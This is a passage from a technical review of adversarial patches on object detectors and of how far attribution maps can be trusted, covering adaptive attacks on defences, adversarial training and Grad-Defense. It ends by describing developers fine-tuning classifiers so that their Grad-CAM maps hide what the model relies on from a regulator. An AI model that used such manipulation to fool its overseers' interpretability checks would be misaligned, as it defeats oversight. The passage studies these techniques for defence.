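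Defences like these can fail when the attacker knows about them. Saha and colleagues trained a separate network to recognise images containing their corner patches, which it did with 98.27% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 5.54% against new patches designed to evade it, and these were nearly as harmful as the originals. Liang and colleagues adjusted their 50 patches to have lower "person" scores, and 28 of them then escaped the Grad-CAM filter, so the high scores were a side effect that many of the patches didn't need.

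Liang and colleagues also propose a defence that shows the detector a growing part of the image and raises an alarm if a person appears and then disappears. This defence, which uses no map, caught 48 of the 50 original patches and 47 of the adjusted ones, with no false alarms on 100 clean images, but took 1.5 seconds per image. The adjusted patches were designed to escape the Grad-CAM filter, so the defence was not tested against an attacker who knew about it.

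Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025), in *SpaNN*, argue that any defence with a single fixed threshold lets an attacker aim just below it. SpaNN adds up the activations in the detector's first convolutional layer and examines how the clusters of high values change over 20 thresholds. The resulting map shows activity and doesn't attribute a detection to parts of the image, so SpaNN can use it to flag an attack but not to explain why the detector missed a person. With one patch per person, SpaNN correctly classified 90.2% of images in a set of clean photographs and successful attacks on YOLOv2. When Byrd Victorica and colleagues designed patches to evade SpaNN, its detection rate fell, but the patches' ability to hide people fell faster. The same patches also weakened two earlier defences, Themis and Jedi, more than those defences' published tests had suggested.

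Mu reports no test of ADAV against an attacker who knows how it works, so ADAV's figures apply to attackers who are unaware of it. Mu argues that a changing patch would still have to pass the comparison with earlier frames, which gives some reason to expect resistance. But that comparison uses a fixed threshold and relies on the first half second of video being clean.

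## Training against attacks and its effect on the maps

The filters and alarms described so far leave the detector unchanged. Retraining changes the network that an attribution map explains, and often makes the maps tidier. Tidier maps are more reliable only if they still match what the detector uses.

### Penalising gradients outside the box

The corner patches of Saha and colleagues worked because YOLOv2 uses context far from the object. Their defence, Grad-Defense, discourages this during training. For a detection with confidence $y$ and box $B$, it adds up the size of the gradient over all channels $k$ in each cell of a feature map. It then divides by the total, so that the values for all cells add up to 1, and rewards the share inside the box:

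$$\beta_{ij}=\sum_k\left|\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right|,\qquad \hat\beta_{ij}=\frac{\beta_{ij}}{\sum_{a,b}\beta_{ab}},\qquad \mathcal{L}=-\sum_{(i,j)\in B}\hat\beta_{ij}$$

The loss is −1 if the whole gradient lies inside the box and 0 if none of it does. In the two-boat example, the right boat's score had the gradient (0.5, 1) one layer before the last. Two thirds of that gradient is in the right boat's own cell, so the loss is −0.67. Training pushes the gradient towards (0, 1), where the loss is −1. The formula uses the size of the gradient, so it also penalises distant cells that lower the score, as the patches do. The loss needs no labels because it uses the detector's own predicted box.

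Saha and colleagues applied the penalty at the sixteenth layer of YOLOv2 and compared it with other defences. They optimised new patches against each version of the detector, with one patch per class:

| Version of YOLOv2 | mAP, clean | mAP, patched | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.85% | 56.24% | 20.61 |
| Grad-Defense | 76.09% | 64.84% | 11.25 |
| Trained on photographs with pasted-in objects | 65.67% | 60.35% | 5.32 |
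| Small receptive fields (1-by-1 filters in the later layers) | 59.55% | 59.57% | none |
| Penalty on the gradient at the pixels | 65.80% | 48.97% | 16.83 |
| Trained on patched images, 30 steps per patch | 70.47% | 50.47% | 20.00 |
| Trained on patched images, 2,000 steps per patch | 64.01% | 41.55% | 22.46 |

Grad-Defense is the most accurate of the defended versions both with and without patches, and it lowers accuracy on clean images by less than a point. Two other versions lose less accuracy when the patch is added, but they start so much lower that they are still less accurate than Grad-Defense.

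Saha and colleagues also show DetGrad-CAM maps in which Grad-Defense uses less context than the original detector. These maps are weak evidence that the detector relies less on context, because DetGrad-CAM multiplies each activation by the same gradient that the training penalises. If that gradient is zero outside the box at the layer used for the map, the map is blank there. The patch results are better evidence because they measure the detector's output.

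With Grad-Defense, the detector still relied somewhat on pixels outside the object's box. A patch that touched no aeroplane lowered the average precision for aeroplanes from 76.3% to 50.9%. Training may not have removed all of the gradient outside the box. Even if it had, a cell inside the box at layer 16 already contains information from pixels outside it, which the penalty doesn't restrict. A gradient also describes only the effect of slight changes, and a patch is a large change. A Grad-Defense map could therefore stay inside the box while a patch in the corner lowered the score.

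### Why a robust classifier's gradient may resemble the image

Adversarial training is the more general defence. Instead of minimising the loss on clean images, it minimises the loss on the worst perturbation within a budget:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(x+\delta,\theta,y)\Big]$$

The usual version searches for a harmful perturbation of each training image, updates the weights so that the network gives the correct output for the perturbed image, and then repeats the search with the new weights. The search is slow for patches. Saha and colleagues spent almost six days on the 2,000-step version in the table, which was less accurate than the undefended detector.

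Researchers noticed that classifiers trained this way have gradient maps that look much more like the photograph. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, offer an explanation based on the distance from an image to the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. For a linear classifier with two classes and the score $\langle x,z\rangle$, that distance is

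$$\rho(x)=\frac{|\langle x,z\rangle|}{\lVert z\rVert}$$

The gradient of the score is $z$, so the same expression measures how well the image lines up with its gradient map. Etmann and colleagues call this the alignment. Suppose an image has two pixels with the values (3, 4). Its distance to the boundary is 3 with weights (1, 0) and 5 with weights (0.6, 0.8). A distance of 5 is the maximum for this image, and the gradient map for the second weights is a scaled copy of the image.

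A deep network isn't linear, but with ReLU units each logit splits into a part from the pixels and a part from the network's bias terms. Let $g$ be the gradient of the gap between the winning logit and its closest rival, $\beta$ the part of that gap due to the biases, and $\alpha$ the alignment of the image with $g$. If $\tilde\rho$ is the distance to the boundary estimated from the gradients, then

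$$\tilde\rho(x)\ \le\ \alpha(x)+\frac{|\beta|}{\lVert g\rVert}$$

Suppose the gap is 3 and $g$ has length 2, so the estimated distance is 1.5. If the pixels contribute 2 to the gap and the biases contribute 1, the alignment is 1. If the pixels contribute 0.5 and the biases 2.5, the distance is still 1.5 but the alignment is only 0.25. A robust network can therefore have a gradient that looks nothing like the image if the biases contribute enough of the gap.

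Etmann and colleagues tested the idea on classifiers made more robust by penalising the length of the loss gradient, a different technique from adversarial training. On ImageNet, the median alignment rose with the median robustness across versions of ResNet-50. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the median alignment rose and then levelled off.

Within any one ImageNet model, a plot of 1,000 images showed no visible correlation between an image's robustness and its alignment, although the correlation was strong on MNIST. Etmann and colleagues attribute the difference to ImageNet classifiers being further from linear. Alignment made up almost 85% of the right-hand side of the inequality in the most robust ImageNet models, compared with less than 55% in the least robust. An engineer investigating one missed pedestrian needs a result that holds for single photographs, which the theory doesn't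 provide.

Alignment also measures resemblance to the image, which is a poor substitute for faithfulness. Adebayo and colleagues ran an edge detector on photographs and got convincing pictures without any network. Etmann and colleagues warn against equating alignment with interpretability. A black pixel adds nothing to $\langle x,z\rangle$, even if the classifier relies on that pixel being black. Changing the colour scale of the images also changes the alignment.

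### Maps from adversarially trained classifiers

Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022) ran a much broader test in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* They made maps with nine methods for 12 ImageNet classifiers, using 2,000 images for each. Five had ordinary training, and five had the same architectures but learned only from adversarial images. The other two used AdvProp, which trains on clean and adversarial images together.

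Nourelahi and colleagues found that the adversarially trained classifiers had better localisation scores only for the three gradient-based methods (plain gradient, integrated gradients and SHAP). They found no significant difference for class-activation methods such as Grad-CAM or masking methods such as RISE. The gradient maps may therefore look better mostly because they have less pixel-level noise. If the robust classifiers had switched to quite different parts of the image, the masking methods should have shown it too.

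The four versions of ResNet-50 also show that more robustness doesn't always bring better localisation:

| Training of ResNet-50 | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | Average confidence | Localisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.15% | 0.35% | 0.89 | Worst |
| Adversarial images only | 56.25% | 36.11% | 0.56 | Best |
| AdvProp, one attack step | 77.31% | 69.02% | 0.91 | In between |
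| AdvProp, five attack steps | 77.01% | 73.55% | 0.90 | In between |

By the accuracy figures, the AdvProp classifiers resist the attack about twice as well as the version trained only on adversarial images, yet their maps fall less reliably on the object. (A loss of under four points to an attack that defeats the ordinary network completely is surprisingly small, so the comparison deserves some caution.)

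The adversarially trained classifiers scored better on deletion with all three groups of methods, but the ordinary classifiers always scored better on insertion. Nourelahi and colleagues trace this to the classifiers' confidence. Average confidence had a rank correlation of 0.88 with average deletion score across classifiers, and the correlation across individual images was 0.78.

In the earlier deletion example, the score fell from 0.9 to 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0, for an area of 0.21. A network that is half as confident at every step goes from 0.45 to 0.15, 0.05, 0 and 0, for an area of 0.11. Its insertion score would also be halved, so the map would look better on deletion and worse on insertion, although it ranks the pixels in the same order. Nourelahi and colleagues advise against using either test to compare networks with different levels of confidence. Dividing each curve by the score of the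 complete image would remove a difference in scale like this one, but not a difference in how the two networks respond to masked images.

Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, tried the reverse by training classifiers of digits and small photographs to have small gradients that match interpretable target maps. They report that this made the classifiers more robust. The targets came from a classifier that had already had adversarial training, so the new classifiers may have copied some of its robustness. Noack and colleagues reply that targets smoothed with SmoothGrad, which look clearer, improved robustness further, but those targets came from the same robust classifier. Using targets drawn from human outlines of the objects would be a better test of whether the robustness came from interpretable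 gradients or from copying.

The measurements of alignment and localisation used maps of clean images, so they don't show whether an explanation attack would change a robust classifier's map less than a standard classifier's.

### Adversarially trained detectors

For detectors, the benchmark by Winter and colleagues also includes a large set of training experiments. They fine-tuned YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN on attacked PASCAL VOC images, then tested them against several attacks. The table gives the mAP of YOLOv3, at an IoU threshold of 0.5:

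| Images used for fine-tuning | Clean | CAA | EBAD, limit 50 | OSFD | PhantomSponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8% | 6.0% | 18.1% | 6.6% | 63.7% |
| Clean | 75.8% | 17.1% | 28.1% | 8.3% | 63.9% |
| PhantomSponges | 74.1% | 35.4% | 36.2% | 27.3% | 73.0% |
| EBAD, limit 50 | 68.7% | 66.8% | 66.0% | 49.4% | 64.7% |
| OSFD | 73.5% | 65.1% | 53.5% | 69.1% | 65.4% |
| 75% OSFD and 25% EBAD | 73.0% | 69.6% | 64.8% | 68.9% | 67.4% |

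Training a detector on one attack protects it unevenly against others. EBAD changes class labels, and a detector trained on it remains fairly weak against OSFD, which also disrupts bounding boxes. Training on a mixture of the two gave the best overall result and lowered clean accuracy by less than three points. With the same mixture, Faster R-CNN lost more accuracy on clean images, falling from 79.3% to 74.3%, but its mAP on OSFD images made to fool it rose from 3.4% to 65.8%.

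These gains probably overstate the protection. The detector trained on OSFD scored 73.9% on images from a weaker version of CAA, slightly above its 73.5% on clean images. An attack designed against the retrained detector should not improve its accuracy, so Winter and colleagues seem to have tested with images made to fool the original network. That would also help explain why fine-tuning on clean images more than doubled the mAP against a weak version of EBAD, from 22.0% to 48.7%. They attribute this increase to the detector adapting to PASCAL VOC. In Saha and colleagues' experiment, where each detector faced new patches, adversarial training didn't help.

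Winter and colleagues measured detections, not attribution maps, so the benchmark doesn't show whether the retrained detectors have more reliable maps. The map measurements for adversarially trained networks described above all come from classifiers and may not hold for detectors. In those measurements, plain gradient maps improved and Grad-CAM maps didn't. ODAM and DetGrad-CAM fall somewhere between the two methods, because they use gradients at a feature map, as Grad-CAM does, but don't average them.

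The benchmark suggests that such a study would be easier on a retrained detector. Under OSFD, YOLOv3 still found 25.6% of labelled objects with the right class without fine-tuning, and 78.1% after training on OSFD. A tester could therefore compare maps before and after the attack for about three times as many objects. The additional objects are probably harder ones, so a fair comparison between the two detectors would use only the objects that both still detect.

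### The cost of forcing neat maps

Odam-Train, the scheme by Zhao and Chan that trains a detector to give separate maps for neighbouring objects, shows what can go wrong when training targets the map. It wasn't designed as a defence, but like Grad-Defense it adds a penalty based on the detector's own gradients. On FCOS, the maps became neater and less faithful:

| Measure, on COCO | Ordinary training | Odam-Train |
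|---|---|---|
| Brightest point inside the box | 91.9% | 93.3% |
| Weight inside the box | 73.1% | 79.6% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 50.33 | 46.66 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 72.68 | 74.45 |

After the training, insertion fell and deletion rose, so both scores got worse. Training can change the detector's confidence, which could distort the comparison as it did for the classifiers. But a uniform loss of confidence would have lowered both scores, so it can't explain this result.

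Zhao and Chan suspected that confining maps to one object conflicts with faithfulness. The lower faithfulness scores suggest that FCOS still uses some context that the map no longer shows. If the detector had stopped using context, a confined map would be correct and the scores need not have fallen. The effect is small, and insertion remains above the 43.35 that D-RISE achieved on the ordinary detector, so Odam-Train may still be worthwhile for telling people apart in a crowd. However, Odam-Train removes the part of the map that matters most for finding a distant cause such as a patch.

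Saha and colleagues report no deletion or insertion scores for Grad-Defense, so we don't know whether its tidier maps also do worse on these tests. Running both tests on the ordinary and the defended YOLOv2, with each curve divided by its starting score, would be a first check.

### Networks trained to give misleading maps

Developers can also use a penalty on the map to deceive. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019), Heo, Joo and Moon fine-tuned classifiers to change their maps while keeping their predictions. In their motivating example, a developer's income predictor relies on race, and the developer hides this from a regulator instead of fixing it. Unlike an explanation attack on the input, this manipulation changes the maps of new images without altering the images themselves.

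One version moves every map to the border of the image. If $h_i(w)$ is the map of training image $i$ for a network with weights $w$, $d$ is the number of cells in the map, and $m$ is a mask with ones along the border and zeros elsewhere, the training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}(w)+\lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{d}\,\lVert h_i(w)-m\rVert_2^2$$

The training used by Heo and colleagues has the same structure as Grad-Defense, which adds a penalty on the gradient to the detector's usual loss, but differs mainly in where it pushes the map. In their experiments, top-1 accuracy on ImageNet fell by only about 2 percentage points. On 10,000 validation images, the training moved the Grad-CAM map to the border for 89.2% of images with VGG19, 97.3% with ResNet-50 and 81.8% with DenseNet-121. Good accuracy and consistent maps therefore don't guarantee that the maps show what the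 model relies on. Nor does passing the weight randomisation test, which Grad-CAM had passed on classifiers.

Another version swapped the maps for two classes. In a composite of elephant and fire engine photographs, the manipulated VGG19's map for the elephant class highlighted the fire engine. The swap nearly worked on ResNet-50 and failed on DenseNet-121.

Heo and colleagues stress that fooling one attribution method often fools others, but their figures are mixed. When they trained VGG19 to mislead layer-wise relevance propagation, the gradient map at the last convolutional layer also moved to the border in 66.8% of images, but the Grad-CAM map did so in only 0.8%. A map can be badly disturbed without matching the border mask, so these figures understate the damage. Still, comparing several methods could expose a careless manipulation, although an attacker could include several methods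 in the penalty.

In *DiffGradCAM*, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) made the deception harder to notice by choosing a border pattern with a typical spread, because an unusually concentrated or spread-out map might arouse suspicion. On DenseNet's 7-by-7 map, they marked 28 of the 49 cells. An even spread over 28 cells has an entropy of ln 28 = 3.33, close to the average of 3.35 reported for some classifiers trained to use the right regions.

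They also propose a map that is meant to resist such training. To cancel any quantity added to every logit, DiffGradCAM replaces the single logit in Grad-CAM's formula with its lead over the others. With $C$ classes, the simplest version subtracts their average:

$$\Delta^c=y^c-\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j\neq c}y^j,\qquad \alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial\Delta^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Suppose one channel responds to the object and raises only the logit for "dog", with a gradient of 2. Another responds to the border and raises every logit, with a gradient of 5 for each. Grad-CAM gives these channels weights of 2 and 5, so the border dominates the map. DiffGradCAM gives them weights of 2 − 0 = 2 and 5 − 5 = 0, so the border disappears from the map.

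Piland and colleagues compared the maps of four ImageNet classifiers before and after fine-tuning with the border pattern. They report that the averaging version of DiffGradCAM matches Grad-CAM on unmanipulated networks and resists the manipulation significantly better. The argument for DiffGradCAM applies only to manipulations that affect the classes about equally, so it gives no reason to expect protection from an attacker who includes DiffGradCAM's own map in the penalty.

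Subtracting the average across classes would also need changes for many detectors. The subtraction makes sense in SSD and other detectors with a softmax, and it resembles the one Tsunakawa and colleagues used for SSD. RetinaNet and RT-DETR have separate sigmoid scores, so adding 5 to every logit raises every score. A border region that does this has changed the detector's output, and subtracting the average would hide that effect. Objectness and box coordinates have no competing classes to subtract.

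Piland and colleagues rule out deletion and insertion for this problem because those tests measure the response to changed pixels, whereas the manipulation changes the network. That is a good reason not to use them to measure how far a map has moved, but they seem well suited to checking whether a map is false. If covering the border leaves the "dog" score at 0.9 and covering the dog lowers it to 0.1, a map that highlights the border is wrong. The manipulated network learned to preserve its predictions only on natural images and may react oddly to masked ones, so it would be sensible to repeat the check with blur and with random values instead of black.
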